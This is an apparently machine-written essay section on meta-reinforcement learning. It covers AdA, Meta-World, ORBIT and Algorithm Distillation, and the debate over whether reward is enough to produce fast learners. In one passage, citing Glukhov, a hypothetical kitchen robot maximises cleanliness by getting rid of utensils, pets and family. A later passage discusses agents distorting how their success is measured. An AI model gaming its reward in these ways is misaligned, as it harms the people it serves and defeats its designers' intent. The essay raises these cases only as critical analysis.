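**Variety.** Work outside reinforcement learning suggests that the range of tasks matters as well as their number. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trains transformers on simple linear prediction problems, each of which corresponds to a direction in space. When the training directions covered too small a region, the transformers learned a solution that worked only in that region. Once the region extended to about 120 degrees from its centre, they could solve problems in every direction. This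 threshold was the same however many dimensions the problems had.

More varied tasks do not necessarily make training slower. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), networks first learn what the tasks have in common and then learn the differences much more quickly. If the same holds for meta-RL, new kinds of task could add fewer outer-loop steps than one would expect. The network also has to remember enough to use that variety. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) finds that networks learning to predict how an environment behaves need both varied environments and a long enough history.

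### What has lowered the cost

**Faster simulators.** Most simulators run on a computer's ordinary processor while the network runs on a GPU. Pignatelli, Liesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NAVIX* that the slower processor and the time spent passing data between machines limit training speed. AdA's figures fit this pattern, since AdA and its teacher both trained on 25 billion steps per week, although AdA's network was much larger. The training times are rounded, but they suggest that the network was not the main bottleneck.

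*XLand-MiniGrid* avoids this problem by running the simulation and the network on the same GPU. Its RL² agent trained at about one million steps per second on a single data-centre GPU and at almost six million on several. On a high-end consumer card it reached about 800,000, or 2.1 million with less precise arithmetic. At one million steps per second, 125 billion steps take about 35 hours.

A step on XLand-MiniGrid's flat grid is much simpler than a step in AdA's 3D world. The software's download page, *JAX-accelerated meta-reinforcement learning environments inspired by XLand and MiniGrid*, is therefore too generous in claiming that users can now reproduce an AdA agent in days. The grid agent normally receives a small table of codes for nearby tiles and colours. When it received images instead, training on one GPU slowed to about 20,000 steps per second. At that speed, 125 billion steps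 would take 72 days.

Fast simulation is also not enough by itself. The researchers trained their RL² agent for one trillion steps on their most varied set of tasks, eight times the combined total for AdA and its teacher. According to the download page, a trillion steps takes less than two days, whereas AdA's setup would have needed about 40 weeks. The agent still scored well below the best possible result. It used a plain recurrent network and trained on randomly chosen tasks, so its results show that a weak method can use a great deal of experience without learning the harder tasks, but not that AdA's methods would fail too.

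**Curricula.** In XLand, agents trained on carefully chosen tasks reached a given score with fewer steps and less computation than agents trained on randomly chosen ones. Early in training, prioritised level replay, the method AdA used, was more efficient per step than a simpler task filter. Per unit of computation, the filter was slightly more efficient at first, and replay overtook it later.

A curriculum can also slow training down. In the grid-world experiments of *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a run of up to 20,000 updates took about 50 hours with random tasks and about 100 with prioritised level replay. Training a simulated walking robot took about 60 and 160 hours respectively. In the grid world, replay saves time only if it reaches the desired result in less than half as many updates. One version of the paper's own method trains the robot on random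 tasks for the first 8,000 updates and chooses tasks actively after that, which cuts the time to 100 hours.

Theory supports a modest saving in experience from training on fewer tasks. *Coreset-Based Task Selection for Sample-Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses training on a representative subset of tasks in a simple control problem. The saving is at most a factor proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the error the designer will accept. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 would double that factor.

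An agent can also learn from records of other agents' training, without acting in the environment itself. Nikulin and colleagues' public dataset of grid-world records contains 113 billion steps. Training on it requires no new experience, but collecting it took 50,000 GPU hours. At the million steps per second that the researchers report, this would be up to 180 trillion steps, about 1,600 times as many as they kept. The real number is probably lower, since some of the time may have gone into processing the data. Still, reuse mainly helps later researchers, and the first group has to generate far more experience than it shares.

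Learning from old data can take little computing power when the tasks are narrow. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on families of simulated robot tasks, such as running at different speeds. Each run uses a single consumer GPU and less than 5 gigabytes of its memory.

An outer loop can also start from a pretrained model. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) applies meta-RL to an existing language model, training it on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and testing it on others, such as Mastermind. It uses only 512 versions of each training game, whereas AdA may have trained on millions of tasks. But the language model had already been trained on a large amount of text, which may account for most of its ability in new games, so the 512 versions are not comparable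 with the experience of an agent trained from scratch.

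## Does the learned speed carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

An outer loop is useful only for the tasks that the trained agent can go on to learn. XLand can supply AdA with new tasks indefinitely, but solving them has no practical use. The practical claim therefore depends on how far a task can differ from the training tasks before the agent stops learning quickly.

A test can be unfamiliar in several ways. It may use a new sample from the training distribution, such as a maze with a new layout. It may use a familiar kind of task but a longer session than the agent trained on. Or it may use a new kind of task, as when a robot that has practised opening doors has to pull a lever. Most of the successes so far were on new samples. Results on longer sessions were mixed. Mikulik and colleagues' small networks performed well, but Duan and colleagues' maze agent and AdA did not keep improving.

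The Bayesian account gives a reason to expect poor performance on new kinds of task. An ideal learner assigns zero probability to any task that the outer loop never drew, and no observation can raise it. Faced with such a task, it would keep interpreting what it observes as unlikely results from a task it knows. Real networks are less rigid, because they tend to respond in similar ways to similar histories. They may therefore still do well on an unfamiliar task that partly resembles a familiar one, but only experiments can show how often they do.

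### A failure on familiar ground

Meta-RL can fail even on new samples. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) describes a 3D video game that DeepMind built to test whether agents learn the hidden structure of a family of tasks. The player dips stones into potions to raise the stones' value, then drops the stones into a cauldron to collect points. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does and what each stone is worth. The chemistry stays the same for a session of ten one-minute attempts and changes with each new session.

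All 167,424 possible chemistries follow the same principles. Potions come in opposite pairs, for instance, so if the red one turns small stones into large ones, the green one turns large stones into small ones. An agent that had learned this principle in the outer loop would learn about two potions from one experiment. Because the designers know exactly how the game generates its chemistries, they could write a near-ideal player that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and searches through all its options in the current attempt.

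| Player | Average score per session |
|---|---|
| Near-ideal player | 284.4 |
| VMPO agent (transformer) | 156.2 |
| VMPO agent, symbolic version of the game | 155.4 |
| Random strategy | 145.7 |
| IMPALA agent | 140.2 |

The random strategy picks a stone, applies potions at random until the stone reaches its top value, and moves on to the next. The better of the two trained agents closed only about 8% of the gap between this strategy and the near-ideal player, and the other did worse than random. The researchers attribute this to the agent's failure to identify the hidden structure. Vision and movement were not the difficulty, because the agent's score hardly changed in the symbolic version, where it receives a list of stones and potions and doesn't have to see or move anything.

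The test chemistries came from the same distribution as the training ones, so the failure was in learning the prior. AdA later learned to handle similar hidden rules, using a larger transformer, a curriculum and distillation. *Alchemy* therefore shows that an agent can train on a well-designed task distribution and still learn a crude strategy, but not that such structure is out of reach for meta-RL.

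### New kinds of task for a robot arm

The standard test of meta-RL on new kinds of task is *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019), a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm at a table, such as opening a window or putting an object on a shelf. They built it because meta-RL researchers had mostly tested on very narrow families of tasks, such as making a simulated robot run at different speeds. They distinguish differences between kinds of task from variation within one kind, which a few numbers can describe. For example, two tasks of reaching for a puck differ only in the puck's position, but no such number can describe the difference between reaching for a puck and opening a window.

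The benchmark has three levels for meta-RL. In ML1, the agent trains on one kind of task with 50 positions of the object and goal, and is tested on 50 new positions. In ML10, it trains on ten kinds of task and is tested on five others. In ML45, it trains on 45 kinds and is tested on five others. The agent isn't told which task it is facing. Positions vary in every task, partly so that the agent can't memorise that an object in a certain place is always a door. The designers chose training tasks that have something in common with the test tasks, so ML10 and ML45 require only moderate generalisation.

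| Method | ML10, training tasks | ML10, new tasks | ML45, training tasks | ML45, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

PEARL summarises recent experience in an explicit estimate of the task. These success rates average the highest rate that each method reached on each task, so they overstate how well every method did. Even so, RL²'s success rate fell from 87% to 36% when the kind of task changed. MAML's fell much less, mainly because it had learned the training tasks less well. On ML45, MAML did better than RL² on the new tasks, which fits Beck and colleagues' view that RL² has more difficulty when test tasks differ from training tasks.

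An average over five tasks can hide large differences between them. *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10 Benchmark* (2025) reports MAML's results task by task, from a run that averaged only 21.0% success on the training tasks and 13.2% on the new ones. The agent closed doors in 42% of its attempts after practising opening them, and swept objects into a target in 20% after practising sweeping. It opened drawers in 4%, although it had learned to close them 55% of the time, and it never put an object on a shelf or pulled a lever. The speed therefore carried over to two close relatives of the training tasks and hardly at all to the other three. The drawer results show that two tasks with the same object can call for different skills, since closing a drawer only takes a push, while opening one also requires a grip on it.

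McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, reran MAML and RL² after finding that the benchmark's reward functions had changed over the years without documentation. In the older version, solving one of the tasks could bring a reward of about 1,200 in a single step, while in the newer one, rewards on all tasks lie between 0 and 10. MAML did equally well with both, but RL² did much worse with the older rewards, probably because its network receives the raw reward as an input and large, uneven numbers make it hard to train. The outer loop maximises the reward and the inner loop uses it as a signal, so designers have to choose a scale that works for both.

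With the newer rewards, the two methods did about equally well on new tasks, and McLean and colleagues call the overall level modest. MAML's success on new tasks was also about the same after training on 10, 25 or 45 kinds of task, though 45 may still be too few to make a difference. A program generated AdA's pool of 500,000 sets of goals and rules, whereas people have to design each Meta-World task by hand. McLean and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks should fill the gap between ML1 and ML10 with a wider and more gradual range of tasks.

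### METTA and the visible goal

The best recent result comes from Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, who report success rates of over 50% on the new tasks of both ML10 and ML45, up to about 40 percentage points ahead of the other meta-RL methods they ran. Their agent has two kinds of memory. Within an attempt, a small network inside the agent acts as its memory, and the agent stores information by changing that network's weights M at every step:

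M ← M − η∇ ½‖f_M(k) − v‖²

Here k and v are two transformed versions of the latest input, which includes the last action and reward, f_M(k) is the memory network's prediction of v from k, and η is the size of the change. The memory network's weights start from the same values in every attempt, so they work like a larger hidden state. When an attempt ends, the agent stores a short summary of it, and in later attempts it uses attention to retrieve the summaries that seem relevant. The outer loop trains everything else on reward, including the transformations that determine what the memory stores, and these parts stay frozen during the test.

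Najar and colleagues then removed parts of the design. Without the summaries of earlier attempts, success on ML10's new tasks stayed at around 30%. Since the positions of the object and goal can change between attempts, the summaries mostly carry over information about the kind of task and how to do it. This suggests that the full agent really does learn from one attempt to the next, although the version without summaries was also trained without them, so it may simply be a weaker agent. When the researchers replaced the within-attempt memory with more conventional recurrent networks, the agents learned the training tasks just as well but did worse on the new ones, so how far the speed carries over depends on the network as well as the tasks.

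Switching off the updates to the memory network, however, made little difference on ML10. Najar and colleagues attribute this to their agents being able to see where the goal is, which leaves little to find out within an attempt. They gave every method in their comparison the same information, so METTA's lead over the other methods is fair. They describe showing the goal as the usual convention for ML10 and ML45, but according to McLean and colleagues, Meta-World hides the goal from meta-RL agents by setting its coordinates to zero. METTA's 50% is therefore not directly comparable with scores from tests in which the agent had to find the goal.

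The updates did help in a version of ML1 in which the agent has to push an object to a hidden goal. The agent was much more successful on its first attempt with the updates than without them, and although the agent without them improved over a session of 25 attempts, five times as many as in training, it never caught up. This is good evidence of fast learning, and of learning that continues in longer sessions, but on a familiar kind of task. METTA's success rate is high on new kinds of task, but the agent can see the goal, so some unknown part of that success is general skill with the arm and not learning.

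A newer method's lead over older ones may also depend on how they are compared. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) presents an agent that learns to predict each task's rewards and movements in a form that allows exact Bayesian updating. It had the highest overall success of eight methods on both ML10 and ML45. But when the methods were ranked on each ML10 task, MAML did slightly better, with an average rank of 2.25 against 2.50. MAML dates from 2017, and newer methods would outperform it more clearly if the problem of new tasks had been solved.

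### Ordinary training as a rival

All these comparisons are between one meta-RL method and another. A simpler approach is to train a single agent on many tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning, then let the same algorithm continue to change its weights on the new task. This second stage is called fine-tuning. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches on three benchmarks where the agent sees only images:

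| Benchmark | Training tasks | New tasks | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, a platform game | Up to 10,000 levels | 20 levels | Fine-tuning did best, and RL² did not improve |
| RLBench, a robot arm | 10 tasks | 1 task, in five different splits | Fine-tuning matched Reptile and beat PEARL |
| Atari | Up to 10 games | 5 games | No clear winner, and training from scratch did about as well |

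Mandi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does at least as well as meta-RL when tasks really differ, and that it is simpler and takes less computation. They recommend fine-tuning as a baseline for all future work.

The result seriously challenges the practical claim, but it is narrower than it looks. RL² was tested only on CoinRun, because the algorithms used on the other two benchmarks learn from stored experience, which does not suit it. The agents also played each new CoinRun level for 2 million steps, while AdA had at most 3,900 steps on a new task. Fine-tuning can be the better method over 2 million steps and still be useless in the first five attempts. RL²'s failure is harder to discount, since it had the same 2 million steps and did not improve at all. Alver and Precup had earlier seen RL² fail on simplified versions of such games, even when the coin was in view from the start.

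Mandi and colleagues offer a reason for PEARL's failure that probably applies more widely. They assume that an agent can always tell which task it faces from a single image, as anyone can tell Pong from Breakout. If so, the outer loop never rewards the agent for working out the task from experience, as in the two-lever game with a light above the good lever. When the agent meets a new game, it therefore has no practice in finding things out. AdA had such practice, because many XLand tasks look alike at the start.

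On this reading, the study is consistent with the theory of meta-RL but limits the theory's use. Many of the tasks people want machines to learn, such as loading a dishwasher and folding a shirt, are easy to tell apart by sight. An agent trained on them would become very skilled but would be under little pressure to learn how to learn, unless the designers also varied hidden features within each task.

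Later research has not settled the matter for robots. Neither Najar and colleagues nor You and Kurniawati compare against a fine-tuned multi-task agent. Fine-tuning does well in imitation learning, where a robot learns from demonstrations instead of reward. *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) combines meta-learning with fine-tuning on a few examples of each new task, and reaches success rates of 56.8% on the new tasks of ML10 and 37.5% on those of ML45. It reaches 87.2% and 79.1% on the tasks it trained on, so performance can drop on new tasks even when robots learn without reward. On new tasks from the more varied RLBench, the same method succeeds only 10.8% of the time.

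### Learning a rule that travels further

An agent's learning can also transfer further if the agent carries over less knowledge about particular tasks. Junhyuk Oh and others used this idea in LPG, a method they introduced in 2020 for learning an update rule. The outer loop learned its rule in small grid worlds, and the rule still worked on Atari games, which look nothing like them. But Mandi and colleagues point out that agents trained with the rule fell short of the best results from hand-written algorithms.

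The update rule that Oh, Farquhar and colleagues published in 2025 closed this gap. Their outer loop trained a population of agents on the 57 standard Atari games and adjusted the rule so that the agents earned more reward. The rule outperformed existing hand-written rules on Atari. It also did better than several leading algorithms on benchmarks that were not used to discover it, which differ from the Atari games much more than closing a door differs from opening one.

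But such a rule only makes slow learning somewhat faster, and agents that use it still need far more steps on a new task than RL² or AdA. The rule can still save more computation than it took to learn, because it applies to so many tasks. If it saved a fifth of the steps on a task that usually takes 10 million, each use would save 2 million steps. AdA saves nearly all the steps on a new task, but only in XLand.

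Discovered rules therefore support the possibility claim differently from AdA, by showing that reward can improve a general learning algorithm. They don't show whether one agent can learn as quickly as AdA and be as widely applicable as an update rule.

### Language models that learn across attempts

Language models start reward training with a much broader prior than any agent described so far, because they have already learned to predict the next token in a very large amount of human text. This earlier training is itself an outer loop, driven by prediction instead of reward. A text often has its own topic, style or pattern, and a model that picks these up from the first few lines will predict the rest better. Training on prediction therefore produces a model that can learn to some extent from the text it is given, with its weights fixed. Any gain from reward has to be measured against this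 existing ability.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* makes such a comparison. Its method, ORBIT, applies the RL² procedure to Qwen3, a family of open language models. The model plays five text games: rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed habits, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. Each session consists of three attempts at the same problem, and the record of earlier attempts stays in the model's context, the text it can refer back to. The reward is the number of successful attempts.

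To update the weights, the training program runs K = 4 sessions of the same problem and compares the reward R of each with the average:

Aₖ = Rₖ − (R₁ + … + R_K)/K

It then makes the choices in a session more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose the four sessions contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 successful attempts. The average is 1, so the last session has an A of +1. Every choice in that session becomes more likely, including the moves of a failed first attempt that revealed what the model needed to know, so a reward for success can encourage exploration.

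The researchers tested the model on two games it had not been trained on. One is a maze in which it sees only its immediate surroundings. The other is Mastermind, in which it guesses a hidden sequence and learns after each guess how close it came. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same five games but rewarded it for single attempts. The table gives success rates on the third attempt for the version with 8 billion weights.

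| Training after pretraining on text | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Reward for single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Reward across three attempts (ORBIT) | 55% | 59% |

In the maze, ordinary training on reward accounts for 23 of the model's 33 percentage points of improvement, and training across attempts added the other 10. In Mastermind, ordinary training made the model slightly worse, and the whole gain came from training across attempts. This is partly because an attempt at Mastermind allows only three guesses, so a player needs the clues from earlier attempts, and a model rewarded only for single attempts was never rewarded for using them.

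This experiment isolates the effect of the meta-RL objective best among the experiments on new kinds of task described here, because the two trained models share their starting weights and training games but differ in whether the reward spans several attempts. ORBIT's success rate also rose with each attempt in both games, while the other model's levelled off or fell.

The test games are only partly unfamiliar, though. Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, where the player also has to find a hidden sequence from structured feedback, and the additional gain from training across attempts was almost four times as large in Mastermind as in the maze. Qwen3's training text very probably includes explanations of Mastermind and of how to search a maze. Two games are also a small sample of the tasks someone might want a model to learn.

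The exploration data also suggest a smaller effect. After a failed first attempt in the maze, the untrained model visited an average of 1.6 new places on its second. The model trained on single attempts visited 4.1 and ORBIT visited 4.7, so most of the increase came from ordinary reward training.

Larger models benefited more. The model with 14 billion weights had the highest success in the third attempt, but its success in the first could fall below that of smaller models. A learner that gives up some early reward to gain information would produce this pattern, which AdA did not show. But the researchers compared the saved version of each model that did best in the third attempt on the test games. That choice favours models that do well late in a session, so it may have produced part of the pattern.

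The outer loop made only 100 updates with 64 sessions each, for a total of 6,400 sessions, or 25,600 if the batch size counts problems instead of sessions. RL² trained on up to 25 million sessions for the random decision problems. Thousands of sessions are too few to teach a network what a maze or a clue is, but they can teach a model that already has this knowledge to use its earlier attempts. Reward seems to have turned a broad prior from text into a better learning strategy with very little additional training.

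ORBIT's sessions were also short. Only three attempts fit into a context of about 32,000 tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the model would keep improving over dozens of attempts, as a person learning a game often does.

### Unfamiliar games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests fast learning in unfamiliar environments more directly. It consists of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to find out by acting what the controls do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning, all of which the mazes and photographs of the 2016 experiments kept fixed. The score measures sample efficiency as well as success, because it takes into account how many actions an agent needs compared with people. An agent that finishes a game only after long trial and error therefore scores low.

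The foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the environments, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified that result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

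These scores answer much of the objection from slow learning as it applies to AI in general. Within eight months, the best models went from failing almost completely to learning new games with efficiency comparable to people's. The format was public, so developers may have trained them on similar games in the meantime, but a model still has to work out the rules of each game for itself.

The scores are much weaker evidence about reward. Both models had learned from human text before they learned from reward, and a benchmark score doesn't show how much each contributed. The score also depends on the software around the model, which people designed and which accounts for the 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two results. To find out what reward contributed, someone would have to test each model on the same games before and after its training on reward, as the ORBIT experiment did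 with Qwen3.

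## Was it reward that produced the fast learner?

Nobody has trained AdA's network on AdA's tasks with a signal other than reward, so the evidence on whether reward produced the fast learner is indirect. Part of it is a list of everything else that went into AdA's training, and the rest comes from researchers who produced fast learners without training them on reward.

### What AdA's designers supplied

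A design choice can change the objective the outer loop maximises, the environment that determines what behaviour earns reward, or only the means of optimising, so that training finds a good policy sooner or more reliably. A better optimiser doesn't undermine the claim that reward produced the fast learner, because the reward-is-enough hypothesis is about what a good reward-maximiser would do and doesn't specify how to build one.

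| Design choice | What it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Reward while the goal is met | Objective | Nothing else earns AdA any reward |
| Tasks with hidden rules | Environment | AdA has to experiment to find out what works |
| Dead-end rules | Environment | Triggering every rule can ruin an attempt |
| Several attempts with resets | Environment and objective | The task starts again, and later rewards count towards the return |
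| Goals in coded form | Environment | Six numbers tell AdA what counts as success |
| Curriculum | Means and, in effect, objective | AdA meets some tasks far more often than others |
| Predicting reward, return and policy | Means | The extra errors help to shape the network |
| Distillation | Means and, briefly, objective | For the first 4% of training, AdA also copies a teacher |
| Attention-based memory | Means | The network can look up individual earlier steps |
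| Choice of training settings | Means | The team preferred settings that produced better adaptation |

The repeated attempts change the objective because AdA's training keeps the discount factor above zero at the boundary between them, so a discovery in the first attempt gets credit for reward in the second. Setting the discount factor to zero at each boundary would leave the tasks unchanged, but training would no longer reward AdA for exploring to improve later attempts.

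The coded goal makes learning in the inner loop easier. It specifies a relation, the shape and colour of two objects, and whether the relation should hold. AdA therefore never has to work out its goal from reward alone, as a person might have to in an unfamiliar game.

The curriculum is meant to make training more efficient, but it also changes how much each task counts in the average that the outer loop maximises. Bauer and colleagues found that scoring tasks by AdA's errors in the last attempt worked better than scoring them by errors in the first attempt or in all attempts. They chose the training settings with an "adaptation metric", which ranks one agent above another only if it does better across the different numbers of attempts. In choosing settings this way, they selected directly for fast learning, though probably without much effect, since they report very little tuning of the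 network's settings.

### The case for reward

AdA earns reward if and only if its goal is satisfied. It gets no bonus for trying new combinations of objects, reducing its uncertainty or doing better than in its last attempt, yet it learned to experiment and improve. This matches Silver and colleagues' prediction that an agent will develop abilities nobody rewarded because they help it earn reward for something else. Similarly, in the two-player version of AdA, the researchers rewarded both players only for meeting a shared goal, and the players learned to divide the work.

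AdA's extra training signals do little to weaken the case that reward produced its fast learning. All of AdA's prediction targets depend on reward, whereas the Atari agent BBF also has one that does not. If every reward were zero, the correct predictions of reward and return would also be zero, and no action would look better than any other. AdA would then have nothing to learn from, apart from some standard regularisation, which keeps a network from changing in extreme ways.

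AdA's teacher also needed reward to learn. DeepMind gave some generations of the earlier XLand agents shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide an agent towards its goal, but AdA's teacher received none. Distillation passed on behaviour that another network had learned from the same kind of reward, and no human demonstrations were used at any point in training.

### The case for the task distribution

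Silver and colleagues set aside the trivial version of their hypothesis, in which a designer gets a behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour. But a designer can also leave the reward unchanged and build a world where only the desired behaviour earns it. Bauer and colleagues did something close to this, building their decision that AdA should learn quickly into the tasks rather than the reward. They say XLand 2.0 has "rich dynamics that necessitate adaptation", and they note that dead-end rules discourage the agent from triggering every rule it can.

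*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) makes a more general argument of this kind. Silver and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that acquires perception, memory and social skills because it is rewarded for cleanliness. Glukhov objects that the robot could also maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. A designer can add constraints to the kitchen or to the reward, but those constraints come from an intelligent human outside the system, who may have to revise them when the family buys a parakeet. Glukhov also points to simulated markets in which traders with no intelligence produce realistic behaviour, and attributes this realism to the rules of the market.

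XLand's rules alone do not explain AdA's fast learning, because the plain recurrent networks that Bauer and colleagues tested faced the same rules and did not learn to adapt. The tasks rewarded fast learning, but the outer loop still had to produce an agent that could do it. A bonus for experimenting would also have been much cruder than the hidden rules, because an agent could collect it by combining objects pointlessly. In XLand, an agent earns nothing until it reaches the goal, so it has to discover which experiments are useful.

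How much credit reward deserves depends on what AdA is compared with. Reward accounts for the difference between AdA and the same network before training, because it supplied all the information about which actions to prefer. The earlier XLand agents also trained on reward for reaching goals in a similar 3D world, but they needed further weight updates to become much better at a single game. Training on reward therefore cannot explain why AdA adapts within minutes and they did not. The likely explanations are the hidden rules and repeated attempts in AdA's tasks, its larger memory, and the reward it receives as an input.

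The second comparison is the relevant one for the objection from slow learning, which starts from the fact that most agents trained on reward learn slowly. Saying that this agent maximised reward therefore does little to explain why it learns fast.

Silver and colleagues accept that the environment shapes which abilities an agent acquires, but say that whether some form of intelligence emerges does not depend on the details, just as human brains acquire sophisticated abilities in any culture. Fast learning in meta-RL is much more fragile, and can disappear if sessions are too short or if the agent can recognise each task immediately. Perhaps every sufficiently rich environment meets the necessary conditions, but XLand meets them because people designed it to, so AdA's success is not evidence that an undesigned environment would meet them too.

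### One environment or many

Meta-RL also looks different from the setting the hypothesis describes. Silver and colleagues describe an agent that maximises one reward in a single complex environment, over a continuing stream of experience. They write that an animal's circumstances are not "parcelled neatly into disjoint, sequential tasks". They mention multiple environments and multiple training lifetimes as modifications researchers make to the standard problem, and warn that solutions to specialised problems do not usually generalise. AdA's training seems to involve both modifications.

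A defender can reply that the tasks are parts of one large environment. Its state is a pair (M, s), where M is the current task and s is the situation within it. The agent never sees M directly. During a session, M stays fixed and s changes according to M's rules. When the session ends, the environment draws a new M from the task distribution p and resets s. Silver and colleagues' definition allows for hidden states, random starting points and resets, so this counts as one environment.

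The objective carries over as well. If every session lasts N steps and γ is 1, the long-run average reward per step is

J / N

where J is the expected total reward of a session. Silver and colleagues accept average reward per step as an objective, and because N is fixed, the policy that maximises J also maximises J / N. Clearing the memory between sessions is harmless in theory. The environment draws each task independently, so an ideal agent that knows the task distribution and can see when a session ends gains nothing by remembering the previous task.

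The reply is formally correct, but the same trick would turn any collection of problems into one environment. A set of labelled photographs becomes an environment if the agent sees one photograph at a time and earns a reward of 1 for each correct label. It matters more that AdA's combined environment differs in several respects from the kind Silver and colleagues had in mind.

In XLand, the agent's actions in one task don't affect the next, except through the curriculum, which follows a rule the designers wrote. In nature, a squirrel that eats its whole store in autumn has none left for winter. Resets also limit the harm from mistakes. If AdA destroys an object it needs, it loses at most the rest of that attempt, while an animal that tests a poisonous berry may die. Exploration therefore brings more reward in XLand than it would in a world without resets.

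AdA also started with an empty memory at least 55 million times, because its 100 billion training steps were divided into sessions of at most 1,800 steps. An agent in one continuing stream would have to develop both its slow and its fast learning in a single lifetime, without any signal that one problem had ended and another had begun.

AdA shows that maximising reward can produce a fast learner in an environment designed to favour one. For the hypothesis to hold, rich environments must also favour fast learning when nobody has designed them to. The best evidence for that is still the existence of animals and people.

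### What a single reward signal can train

People became fast learners without a designer, but it is debatable whether reward was responsible. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes complains that Silver and colleagues do not clearly separate evolution, seen as an outer loop that maximises reproductive success, from learning within one lifetime from a reward signal in the brain. He finds their hypothesis trivially true of evolution, which did produce human intelligence. He thinks it is mostly false of learning within a lifetime, because brains also learn by prediction, use several other training signals and contain circuits fixed by the genes.

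AdA fits the first reading. It is evidence that reward works as an outer loop, but it leaves open whether the learner inside runs on reward alone. Still, "trivial" seems too harsh a word for the result. Evolution produced fast learners over hundreds of millions of years, but that did not guarantee that engineers could do it in five weeks with a simulator, even for a narrow range of tasks.

Byrnes's main example is a songbird. To learn which muscle movements produce a good song, the bird needs more reward the better it sounds. But it also has to divide its time between practising and looking for food, and the worse it sings, the more it needs to practise. If practice feels rewarding only when the bird sings well, a bad singer will give up. Rewarding improvement instead does not solve the problem, because a bird that improves slowly would still find practice unrewarding. According to Byrnes,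 the bird's brain evolved to send one signal to the part that controls the song and a different one to the part that decides whether to practise.

An outer loop can avoid this conflict. If it adds up reward over a whole session, bad singing early on is worthwhile when it leads to good singing later, so a single total can train both the singing and the decision to practise. The small agent that pulled a low-reward lever to gain information had learned a simple version of this. But the method takes many simulated lifetimes, and it works only if later rewards are weighted heavily enough. AdA's training counted rewards from later attempts, though less than immediate ones. The learner this method produces might also use several internal signals, as the bird does.

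Similarly, Vamplew and colleagues note that evolution has a single objective, reproductive fitness, but the animals it produces pursue food, water, company and much else, and reproduction itself may not be one of their goals. Even for salt, the body combines signals from taste, swallowing and the blood. The inner loop can therefore have many goals even when the outer loop has a single reward.

A second example in *Reward Is Not Enough* concerns perception. Suppose that whenever something bad happened, a learning rule changed a man's whole brain to make the bad signal less likely. He wakes up in a tent and sees a huge spider running towards him. He might learn to avoid camping, which would be sensible, but he might also learn to keep his eyes shut when he hears scuttling, or to stop recognising spiders. Byrnes concludes that perception has to learn from something other than the main reward,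 such as predicting the next sensory input.

AdA is a partial counterexample, because signals derived from reward trained all of it, including its vision. It still sees well enough to solve most of its tasks. It avoids wishful thinking because the simulator checks whether the goal has been met, so mistaking a sphere for a cube can only reduce its reward. A brain has to judge for itself whether something bad has happened, so it can remove the bad signal by distorting what it sees. Training everything on one reward is much safer when the agent cannot influence how its success is measured.

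### Fast learners trained on prediction

If reward were needed to produce a fast learner, other training signals should fail. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tested this with a method that never maximises reward when it trains the fast learner. Algorithm Distillation has two stages:

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns each of many tasks separately, and the researchers save its whole history, from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilled ones.
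2. A transformer learns to predict each action in these records from what came before it, over a stretch long enough to span several attempts.

The second stage minimises

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

where n labels the record, a is the recorded action, o is the current observation and h is the history before it, including past rewards. The loss is small when the transformer gives high probability to the actions that the original learner took. Since that learner kept getting better, predicting its next action well means predicting a slightly better player than the one in the recent history. When the trained transformer then acts on a new task, its own attempts become the history, and it improves with its weights fixed.

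Laskin and colleagues tested the transformer in dark rooms, where the agent knows its position but has to find an invisible goal, and in a 3D water maze with a hidden platform. In one version of the dark room, the agent had to find a key and then a door. That version has 6,561 possible tasks, of which fewer than 2,000 appeared in training, and the transformer came close to the best possible score. In all the dark rooms, it matched an RL² agent trained for a billion steps, and it came within 13% of that agent in the water maze.

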